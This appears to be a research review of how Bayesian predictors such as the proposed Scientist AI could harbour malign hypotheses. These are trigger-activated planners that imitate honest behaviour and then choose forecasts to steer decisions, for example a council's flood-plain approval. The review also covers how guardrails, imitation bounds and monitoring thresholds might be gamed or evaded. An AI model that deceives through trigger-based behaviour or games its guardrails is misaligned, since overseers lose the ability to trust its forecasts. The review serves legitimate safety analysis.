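*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses which slots to use. It starts with a small template and adds slots if the gain in certainty about the answer justifies the extra complexity. In one test question, a florist named Kavya has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. With slots only for what she observed and believes, the system gives a 50% probability that she does. It then adds her goal and her action, which are informative because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use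 roses she knew were damaged.

AutoToM answered 81% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it runs on. Templates the researchers chose by hand scored 83%. A version that always used the same belief-and-goal template did well on the benchmark it suited and poorly on others.

But GPT-4o proposes the contents of each slot and estimates every probability in the calculation. The template restricts only how the system combines these probabilities, not how GPT-4o produces them. AutoToM relies on GPT-4o to handle open-ended stories, so its success doesn't show that a restricted class could do the same.

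### Too tight or too loose

A designer who wants to keep malign hypotheses out needs a restrictive template, but real people don't fit one. For instance, looking at the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A template with slots for beliefs and goals has no obvious place for this. The designer can add a parameter for it, but psychologists have described hundreds of other biases. The model will treat any bias the designer leaves out as noise, even if it is systematic.

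Goals are harder still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their model considers only a finite list of goals, while the goals people pursue are easily infinite. They suggest writing goals as probabilistic grammars or programs. This would make the template fit far more people, but if a goal can be any program, the template places almost no restrictions on behaviour.

A construction in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. For any pattern of behaviour $\pi$, one can define a goal that gives a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ would do and 0 for anything else. A planner that considers only its immediate reward will then reproduce $\pi$ exactly. Limiting the foresight of the decision rule therefore achieves nothing, because the program in the goal slot can search as deeply as it likes to work out what $\pi$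 would do. Ostwald and colleagues similarly note that a suitable cost function can make any policy optimal, though it need not meaningfully explain the behaviour.

Malign hypotheses can then return even if the designer has fixed what everyone controls. Suppose the council asks what its engineer will write in next month's flood report. A hypothesis could fill the engineer's goal slot with a program that copies her normal behaviour until a trigger occurs, and then rewards whichever report would lead the council to approve the houses if the council expected that report. The real engineer has no such goal, so the forecast is false, and a planner chose it for its effect on the council. Cohen and colleagues' altered models of trusted humans work the same way.

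A template with changing goals doesn't have to allow this. In Baker and colleagues' version, a goal can change at any step with the same small probability, so no hypothesis can specify when the change happens. A designer could also restrict goals to short lists of facts to bring about. With 100 facts to choose from, there are 161,700 three-fact goals, and picking one takes about 17 bits, which is too few to encode a search program.

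There may be a template that is flexible enough to model real people without being nearly universal, since nobody has proved otherwise. The existing evidence for such a template comes from mazes, puzzles and short stories in which the researchers decided in advance what the agents could want.

### When goals and biases look alike

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner $p$ and a goal $R$, which together produce the behaviour $p(R) = \pi$. They show that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because for every $\pi$ there is a planner that ignores its goal and does $\pi$.

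A preference for simple explanations might seem to solve this, but they show that it doesn't. Suppose the developer writes skilful letters asking for a permit. These pairs all produce the same letters:

| Planner | Goal | Length of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, with human biases | Get the permit | Probably longer than the next two |
| Ignores the goal and writes these letters | None | Close to the shortest possible |
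| Maximises immediate reward | Write exactly these letters | Close to the shortest possible |
| The first planner in reverse, which does what would best serve the opposite of its goal | Avoid the permit | About the same as the first |

The lengths assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a goal, have short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the first row's entry but don't prove it. They reason that separating a person's goals from their mistakes takes many judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. People from different cultures make these judgements differently, and one person may change their mind when somebody presents the question another way.

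All four pairs predict the same letters, so the ambiguity does not affect prediction. It does matter to a designer who hopes to detect malign hypotheses by reading their goal slots. If the decision rule can vary, then for every hypothesis with a dangerous goal, another of about the same length makes the same predictions with the opposite goal in its slot.

Fixing the decision rule removes the twins, which is an advantage of templates. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a choice a *normative assumption*, because it determines what counts as rational and observations alone can't establish it. If the assumption is wrong, the system will mistake biases for goals. For example, if the decision rule leaves out forgetfulness, someone who forgets to post a letter appears not to want it delivered.

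### Institutions as games

A council, a court or a market is made up of people, so a designer might hope to describe it as a game between completed forms. Treating the whole institution as one agent often fails. Suppose a council of three is choosing between a levee, a park and houses:

- **First member:** levee, then park, then houses.
- **Second member:** park, then houses, then levee.
- **Third member:** houses, then levee, then park.

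A majority prefers the levee to the park, the park to the houses, and the houses to the levee. Three templated agents and a voting rule easily reproduce this cycle, which no single agent with a fixed ranking can produce.

This approach requires much more computation when the members reason about each other. AutoToM can represent one person's beliefs about another's beliefs, and it scored 73% on a benchmark of such questions. If each of ten lawyers considers what every other lawyer thinks, to a depth of three, each has $9^3 = 729$ chains of reasoning to follow. With a thousand traders, each has about a billion. A designer can reduce the computation by treating the other traders as a crowd, but this may fail when one large trader matters.

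Games can also have several stable outcomes, so the template needs a rule for choosing among them. In the bank run, for example, expectations of calm and of panic are both self-fulfilling. If each hypothesis can supply its own rule, that rule could use a planner to choose, and the class would again contain malign hypotheses.

The rules of institutions are a further difficulty. People write contracts, tax codes and trading software, and they keep inventing new kinds. A hypothesis class that covers them needs a language for rules, and that language has to be nearly universal because trading software can be any program. The designer could let hypotheses use rules that appear in the data, as with the programs in the programming textbook, but no others. That would work for published rules but not for the unwritten ones that govern much of what happens in an office or a parliament.

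### When no template is correct

If a designer keeps the template tight, no completed form will be quite right. The posterior then generally settles on the form closest to the truth, which can be a strange one. The measure of closeness uses logarithms, so it heavily penalizes a form that gave almost no probability to an action that occurred. Jewson notes that removing a single outlier can change the inferences considerably.

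Suppose one form assigns a probability of 99.9999% to a councillor voting her usual way, and another assigns 90%. After she has voted that way 99 times, the odds favour the first form by about 34,000 to 1. If she then votes the other way once, out of spite, the odds favour the second form by 3 to 1. The system now assigns about a one-in-thirteen chance to her next vote being unusual, although only one of her 100 votes so far has been.

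The posterior may also never settle. Suppose the class contains only coins with a fixed bias, and the data are one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that is about to stop appearing. People's behaviour can shift in a similar way when a new law or technology changes what they can do.

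Averaging can also make predictions worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted polynomials to data whose true average is zero everywhere. About half the points were noisy, and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The models' only error was to assume the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line, which predicts best of all the models in the class, had substantial prior weight.

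With 100 points, the Bayesian average was nevertheless a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In related experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models as the data grew. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, Bayesian averaging worked very well, even though those points lay exactly on the correct line.

This happens because a mixture of wrong models can give the data a higher probability than any single model in the class, and Bayes' rule favors such mixtures. The mixture therefore gets an excellent logarithmic score but predicts the average poorly and gives a poor estimate of its own accuracy. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether this happens with real data. For a guardrail, the poor estimate of accuracy would be the most worrying part.

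They repair the problem by making the learner trust the data less. In the notation of the first section, the posterior weight becomes proportional to

$$w_\nu \, \nu(x)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\eta = 1$, and at $\eta = 0$ the learner ignores the data. Their method chooses $\eta$ from the data and settled on about 0.4 for the polynomials, which gave very good predictions. At that rate, evidence of 1,000 to 1 counts as only 16 to 1.

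Jewson reviews other remedies that replace the logarithmic score with one that penalizes surprises less severely, which would reduce the damage from the spite vote. But changing the score generally also changes its scale, so the resulting uncertainty means little until someone calibrates it.

None of these remedies helps against $m$ if the class contains it, because they leave the odds between $m$ and $h$ at $2^{-50}$ until the trigger occurs. After the trigger, a lower learning rate gives the evidence against $m$ less weight, so the learner takes longer to reject it. The restrictions on the template must therefore keep $m$ out of the class on their own.

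### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy has a more radical response to misspecification. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explains that an ordinary Bayesian learner is certain that the world is no more complex than its hypotheses. This belief is false of the real world, and no amount of data can correct it.

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some things open. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits. One hypothesis might be the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0. It gives no probabilities for the odd-numbered bits, which could follow a pattern too complex for any computer. The learner can still discover that the even bits are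 always 0 and use this. Averaging over the set would instead give a definite probability to every odd bit, and those probabilities would probably be wrong.

In the town, a hypothesis could describe how the river responds to rainfall and make no claim about the council's votes. If the physical model is right, the truth is in the set of possibilities the hypothesis allows, however complicated the residents are. A designer could then keep the class tight without making it misspecified, which considerably eases the tradeoff for questions about the river.

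It helps less with questions about people. If a hypothesis leaves the votes open, the probability that the council approves the houses can be anything from 0% to 100%. A more useful hypothesis might require that at each step people follow their templates with a probability of at least 90%, and leave the rest open. If the template gives a yes vote a probability of 70%, the overall probability of a yes vote is between 63% and 73%. But the range widens quickly over a series of steps. If a plan has ten steps and the template gives each a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is between 21% and 63%. A guardrail that acted on the upper end of such ranges would withhold many harmless answers.

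Letting hypotheses leave some things unspecified doesn't exclude malign ones either. A single distribution is a set with one member, so the class of all computable sets of distributions still includes $m$. The designer still needs the same restrictions, but infra-Bayesianism makes it possible to impose them without giving up realizability.

To address malign priors, Kosoy proposes a further development called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, discussed in AXRP's episode 14 (2022). Its hypotheses describe the universe without giving the predictor's own viewpoint a special place. This is meant to remove the advantage that Christiano's simulators get from the description length needed to locate the observer. Kosoy conjectures that agents in the same universe would then come to agree, so a predictor would not conclude that it was in a simulation when its users had no reason to think so. At the time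 of the interview, Kosoy had not proved this or any bound on the losses of such agents, and whether a computer could run them efficiently was largely an open question. Even a complete proof would not affect $m$, because $m$ uses the honest hypothesis's own description of where the data come from and so gets no advantage from the description length needed to locate the observer.

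## Whether malign hypotheses can be kept from mattering

No known restriction on a hypothesis class excludes $m$, the altered flood model, while still letting the class explain people in general. A designer may therefore have to admit malign hypotheses and limit their influence. One way is to change how the predictor combines its hypotheses, so that a malign one can't determine an answer by itself. LawZero instead argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that misleads people in a coordinated way.

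### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

In an average, one hypothesis with a large weight can decide the result. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda replace the average with a minimum in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their program learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, by watching what she does. Each hypothesis is a complete rule for her behaviour. There is no separate training phase, because the program can always hand a decision back to her and learn from her choice. At each decision it does the following:

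1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to decide.

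Suppose the program imitates the engineer who reviews building applications for the council. An honest hypothesis gives a 70% probability that she objects to the houses on the flood plain and a 30% probability that she approves them. A malign hypothesis gives 100% to approval. The lower of the two probabilities is 0% for objecting and 30% for approving, so the program approves by itself with 30% probability and otherwise asks her. The malign hypothesis could not raise that probability even if it had nearly all the weight.

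As long as the program keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A malign hypothesis can still shift the outcome toward some actions by blocking others. Suppose the program approves by itself 30% of the time and refers the other 70% of cases to the engineer. If the honest hypothesis is right, she approves 30% of those, so the total probability of approval is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 51\%$. At any one decision, this effect can at most double the probability of an action, so an action that she would never take stays impossible. Her answers also count as data, so a malign hypothesis tends to lose weight soon after its trigger occurs.

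Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $A$ the number of possible actions, and $w$ the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The main theorem on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Because the sum over an infinite future is finite, questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. A companion theorem shows that the program keeps the true hypothesis forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The designer therefore has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$.

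Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the program on an imaginary travel agency. The demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. The class contains 531,441 hypotheses about the clients' tastes. A client leaves once some other set of tastes explains the recommendations 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the program asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the requests for a restaurant.

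The program did far better than the theorem guarantees. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, as in the example, and equal prior weights, the right-hand side of the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while the sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in a run. The paper calls this dependence on $\alpha$ and $w$ a weakness and leaves open whether anyone can improve it.

Another theorem bounds the probability of any bad event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The bound is similarly weak for events that are merely improbable, though an event she would never cause keeps a probability of zero. This theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. All the safety results assume that the class contains the true hypothesis.

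The advantage of the agreement rule is that honest hypotheses don't have to outweigh malign ones. Suppose the simulators' program in Christiano's argument is 20 bits shorter than the honest one. It then has about a million times the weight, and a weighted average of the two programs' predictions would follow it almost completely. The agreement rule would still keep the honest hypothesis if $\alpha$ were below about one in a million.

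This approach takes a lot of computation. If the true hypothesis is 500 bits long, $\alpha$ has to start below $2^{-500}$, and the program has to find and compare every hypothesis that passes that threshold. Watching the demonstrator for a while before acting usually helps, because it raises the weight of the true hypothesis. It helps least when many rivals each differ from the true hypothesis at only one step, since each observation then removes only one of them. The variants of $m$ with different triggers are like this, although their small combined weight limits their effect.

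Forecasting raises a further difficulty because nobody can tell the council whether the plain will flood in ten years, whereas the engineer can always say what she would do. If a predictor's hypotheses disagree about the flood, it has to return no answer, perhaps for ten years.

### Imitation with and without a search for reward

An ordinary Bayesian imitator needs this protection even though it has its own guarantee. That guarantee limits how often the imitator gives too little probability to what the person does, but it puts a much weaker limit on the probability of actions that the person never takes.

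Cohen and colleagues use an example like this one to show that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never presses a red button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The imitator loses only 0.01 nats when she leaves the button alone, so its score is nearly perfect. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, but its divergence from the person is infinite because she never presses it.

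In a new situation the data can't rule out the button, so a careful imitator must give it some probability. Among the behaviours the data can't rule out, a simplicity prior gives more probability to those with short descriptions, including some that no human would show. The partner hypotheses in Cohen and colleagues' theorem are an extreme case, since they describe an agent that copies a person until something unprecedented happens and then pursues a goal.

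Sampling from the imitator rarely produces such behaviour, but reinforcement learning searches for it. In the Mixtral experiment, where agents playing a teacher learned to stay silent, GPT-3.5 compared their conversations with the unmodified model's. It chose the unmodified teacher over agents allowed 20 nats of divergence 89% of the time, and over agents allowed 10 nats 85% of the time. The problem was no smaller in longer conversations, even though the same allowance had to cover more words, because staying silent used almost none of it after the initial switch.

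Cohen and colleagues therefore propose measuring divergence from the agreement-based imitator. As long as this imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of her. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They could not test the proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the kept hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

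Imitating humans without searching for reward looks much safer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts. The imitator would have to acquire such power before using it, and there are plenty of data on people failing to acquire it, even though there are none on what people would do with it.

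They then answer six arguments for the opposite view, including Christiano's. They repeat the objection to Christiano that a direct search for important situations is simpler than a story about beings who conduct that search, and add that if the story were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives. Wyeth's point about the observer weakens this second argument, because a person can take their own existence into account in a way the Solomonoff mixture does not.

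Another of the six arguments, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns a planner inside the predictor that decides what to compute next. The planner's goal is accuracy, and more computers would improve accuracy, so it might try to seize them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. A model in which those choices affect only the computation fits the planner's experience and is simpler than one that connects them to the rest of the world. The planner would therefore have no reason to think it could seize more computers.

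That reply is much less effective against $m$. Scientist AI has to answer questions about what would happen if it published a given number, so its hypotheses already connect its outputs to the world. $m$ can use that connection without incurring an extra complexity penalty.

### The theorem about trained networks

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio and colleagues formalize Scientist AI, takes a different approach to influence. The network that training produces depends partly on chance, because its starting values and the order of its examples are random. Theorem 5.26 considers all the networks that a training process might produce and bounds the probability of getting a dangerous one.

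The designers first name a harmful event $H$. They call a network dangerous if the log-odds of $H$ are higher when the system answers questions behind its guardrail than when it never answers, by more than a chosen threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$. A threshold of 0.7, for example, allows the odds of $H$ to roughly double.

The theorem then sorts networks into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. It uses two quantities:

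- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks have random values.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The conclusion is that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof takes three lines. Write $\nu_t(B)$ for the probability that the network is in band $B$ after $t$ steps, and $\nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B)$ for the fraction of networks in that band that are dangerous. Then

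$$\begin{aligned} \nu_t(\text{dangerous}) &= \sum_B \nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\, \nu_t(B) \\ &\le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\, \nu_0(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\, \nu_t(B) \\ &\le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} \end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the definition of $C_{\text{bad}}$ and the third uses the definition of $R_{\text{shell}}$. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so they drop out.

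The figures in this table are invented, with $C_{\text{bad}} = 50$:

| Loss | Dangerous before training, per billion | Most that training allows, per billion | Share of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 50 | 5% |
| Medium | 4 | 200 | 15% |
| Low | 2 | 100 | 80% |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is 4 per billion, so the theorem gives a bound of 200 per billion. Averaging the third column, weighted by the shares in the last column, gives a tighter bound of about 113 per billion.

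Training makes accurate networks enormously more common, as intended. Sorting networks into bands of similar loss removes this effect, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ measures only whether training favours dangerous networks over harmless ones that are about equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training is consequence-invariant and so never rewards an answer for its effects. Training could still favour dangerous networks by coincidence, for example if they tended to lie in flatter regions, where training settles more easily.

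Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once one accepts the condition that defines $C_{\text{bad}}$. Its usefulness depends on whether the two quantities are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly.

### How rare dangerous networks are

The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ for the mental-health chatbot illustrates how small $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be, but it treats 10,000 errors as independent. Bengio and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction of networks that make the whole pattern of errors, so it could be vastly larger than this figure if the errors are correlated.

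In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) estimated that about one move in 100 in Go is good enough against a reasonable opponent. Random play would then find a winning line of 100 moves with a probability of $10^{-200}$. By the same reasoning, it would win 100 games in a row with a probability of $10^{-20{,}000}$, exactly the chatbot figure. But a program that can win one game can win a hundred without any extra code, so how rarely random moves win is little evidence of how rare winning programs are.

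Random networks aren't random programs, so this doesn't show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large. But Cohen and colleagues mention Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximately favour short programs. If random starting values already favour simple functions, a coordinated pattern of errors with a short description will be much more common than the chatbot figure suggests.

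An appendix to Bengio and colleagues' paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a network's errors as a vector in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose the harm depends on 10,000 questions out of a trillion. If the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, these questions account for an average of one part in $10^8$ of its squared length. The probability that they account for at least half is below $e^{-4{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

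The estimate depends on the directions being about equally likely. According to the appendix, it can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions that very many networks share. That seems quite possible, since a network uses the same internal parts to answer many questions. One distorted concept of risk could change its answers to all 10,000 questions at once.

Experiments could help mainly by refuting optimistic estimates. Researchers could train many networks, sort them by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding several would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ is too large. If they found none among 1,000 random networks in a band, they could conclude only that the dangerous fraction of that band is probably below 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can't certify on their own that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. That would require either a structural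 argument or calibrated sampling from the bands.

### When the posterior itself leans on a malign hypothesis

The theorem covers networks that deviate from the posterior. A separate risk is that the posterior itself gives a malign hypothesis a large weight. Better training makes this risk worse, because a more accurate network reproduces that hypothesis's forecasts more closely.

The definition of danger can't reveal this problem, because it measures harm with the posterior's own probabilities. Suppose $H$ is the event that people drown in the new houses, and the system is about to publish a low flood risk. Both hypotheses in the class put the probability of $H$ at 0.1% if the system doesn't publish. If it does, the honest hypothesis puts the probability at 10%, but the malign one still puts it at 0.1%, because its planner wants the guardrail to release the forecast.

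| Weight of the malign hypothesis | Posterior probability of drownings if published | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-15}$ | 10% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.11% | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail withholds the forecast in the first row and releases it in the second. The posterior in the second row also counts as safe by the paper's definition, although the honest hypothesis still predicts a rise of 4.7. Bengio and colleagues say that their result is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question.

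Their main reason for trusting the posterior is that the prior is meant to be neutral. According to Remark 3.9, a broad prior that favours short descriptions does not favour hypotheses for their effects after deployment, and updating reweights hypotheses only by how well they explain the data. They add that mechanisms coordinated enough to sustain a difficult, harmful course of events should occupy a small part of the space of models.

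The update ignores consequences, but the hypotheses it reweights can still include agents that choose predictions for their effects. Similarly, a newspaper with no agenda that always prints the forecaster with the best record can end up printing one who has an agenda.

The claim that malign hypotheses are rare has a different weakness. Their influence after the data arrive depends on their prior weight relative to the honest hypotheses that fit equally well, not on their share of the whole prior. Suppose the best honest hypothesis is 500 bits long and a malign one is 490. Both start with a minute share of the prior, around $10^{-150}$, but if both fit the data equally well, the malign one ends with about 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. The rarity of malign hypotheses would be reassuring only if honest ones had much more prior weight.

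All the variants of an honest hypothesis $m$ together have only a small fraction of its weight, so the neutral-prior argument is sound for altered honest hypotheses. When applied to the simulators in Christiano's argument, however, it assumes the answer to the disputed bit count, since their program might be shorter than that of any honest hypothesis. Neutrality between outcomes doesn't help with that count, because a prior can be neutral in this sense and still favour the simulators for the simplicity of their universe.

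According to Appendix C.3, people could find a dominant malicious explanation by asking the system to explain the data. This depends on the statements in its answer meaning what they appear to mean. Bengio was asked after his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, and he named the possibility that the meanings of unobserved variables drift. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing for it by comparing the system's use of language with an ordinary language model's.

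The theorem's safety argument still assumes that the posterior itself, behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of $H$ by no more than $A_{\text{safe}}$ over the whole period of use. Remark 5.28 states this assumption and notes that checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee it. If the guardrail lets each answer add 0.01 to the log-odds and the effects accumulate, 1,000 answers add 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. A designer can divide the total allowance among the answers, but a total of 0.7 leaves only 0.0007 for each of the 1,000. The system would also still use the posterior's probabilities to measure these amounts.

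The agreement rule suggests a better guardrail for this case, which could use the highest probability of harm that any leading hypothesis gives instead of the average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proves that, for a guardrail of this kind, with high probability the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among a finite set of leading theories, provided the true theory is in the class and has some prior weight. In the flood example, a guardrail that kept hypotheses with as little as 0.01% of the weight would use the honest estimate of 10% and withhold the forecast, even with 99.9% of the weight on the malign hypothesis.

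Such a guardrail lets any leading hypothesis veto an answer, so one that predicts harm everywhere could block nearly all answers. A planner could also use the veto selectively. If the council approves houses whenever it receives no warning, a malign hypothesis can secure the permit by assigning a high probability of harm to each warning, which the guardrail would then block. Bengio and colleagues assume in their framework that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

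### Whether the guarantee presupposes what it should provide

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises the earlier bound from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* as circular. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note under the site's ban on text written with AI help, but its argument deserves an answer. The bound holds only if the hypothesis class contains the true theory. Establishing this for a system that answers questions about everything would require verifying that its model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the bound. If the assumption fails, the bound provides no guarantee, not even a weaker one.

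The note also objects to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. A predictor may have no goals, but anyone can build an agent around it, and no theorem about training can prevent that. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and larger agentic systems from their 2026 safety argument, so the objection points to risks outside the argument's scope but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The proof of Theorem 5.26 never uses the assumption that the class contains the truth, so the circularity objection doesn't apply to it in its original form. A similar objection does apply to $C_{\text{bad}}$. To measure $C_{\text{bad}}$ exactly, researchers would need to know what fraction of trained networks in each band is dangerous, and if they knew that, they could add up the fractions without the theorem.

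The best reply is that one can support a premise without first establishing the conclusion. Engineers calculate that a bridge will stand from the strength of its steel, which they measure by testing samples before building it. Researchers could likewise choose a harmless stand-in for danger, such as a coordinated pattern of mistakes about chess endings, and check whether training makes that pattern more common among networks with the same loss. Training also does not reward consequences, which is an independent reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

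This is a good reply for the network but not for the posterior, because no experiment before the trigger can distinguish $m$ from the honest hypothesis, and the system's own estimates of harm don't help if a malign hypothesis produces them. For readers who doubt the premise about $C_{\text{bad}}$, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computation the network approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior is. That result doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$, but it still assumes that the posterior is safe. This is reasonable if the only malign hypotheses are altered honest ones with tiny weights. But if the simulators' program is shorter than every honest one, the assumption may well be false, and a network that reproduced the simulators' forecasts perfectly could count as safe.

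## What language models trained on human text contain

Nobody can compute the Bayesian posterior over all causal models, but developers have fitted large language models to an enormous amount of human text. In *pretraining*, the first stage, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the network gives high probability to the next word in text that people wrote. Each setting of those numbers is a complete rule for assigning probabilities, so it is a hypothesis. The network's architecture determines the hypothesis class, which is broad, though subject to the limits on transformers described earlier.

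Training produces one hypothesis from this class, whereas a Bayesian learner would average over all of them. Anything researchers find inside a trained network must therefore be in the class. Failing to find something is only weak evidence about the class and about posterior weights, because training may never have reached it.

A single network can also behave like a mixture on a smaller scale. If a letter might come from a banker or a fraudster, a good forecast of its next sentence combines what each would write and adjusts their weights as the letter goes on. A network could therefore describe many people who plan without being a planner itself.

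### Look-ahead inside networks

The clearest evidence of planning comes from networks that learned from games, not from human text. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network can choose a move in a single pass, without a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) shows that the network relies at least partly on considering later moves. The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, then replaced some of the network's internal values and measured how much its choice of move changed. Replacing the values for squares where later moves would land had unusually large effects.

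That experiment followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal between positions. The comparison matters because a planner, as defined here, has to compare possible outputs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned priors can override its look-ahead when it selects a move.

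In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planning procedure. They located plans in its internal values, and changing those plans changed its behaviour. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time. But the agent was rewarded for success at the puzzle, so the study can't show that predicting text produces planners.

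For text, the best-known example is a rhyme by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Given a line about grabbing a carrot, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that an internal representation of "rabbit" influenced the line before the word appeared. Altering that representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Before the study, Anthropic's researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word with little forethought.

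Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to prepare a suitable context for it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's internal values is not enough. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.

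One test had models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The word "accountant" requires "an", so a model has to determine the noun before the article. The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". Switching off the internal features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

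Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Given 985 opening lines, the largest model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its internal values to favour a different rhyme, it ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words did, so the model was selecting a rhyme in advance without choosing the earlier words to fit it.

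These results support the second premise of the dilemma only modestly. People choose "an" because they are about to say "accountant", so a network that predicts them well needs a similar way of anticipating the noun. None of these experiments found a model comparing how readers would react to different sentences. The Qwen-3 models had also gone through instruction tuning, so most of the evidence does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

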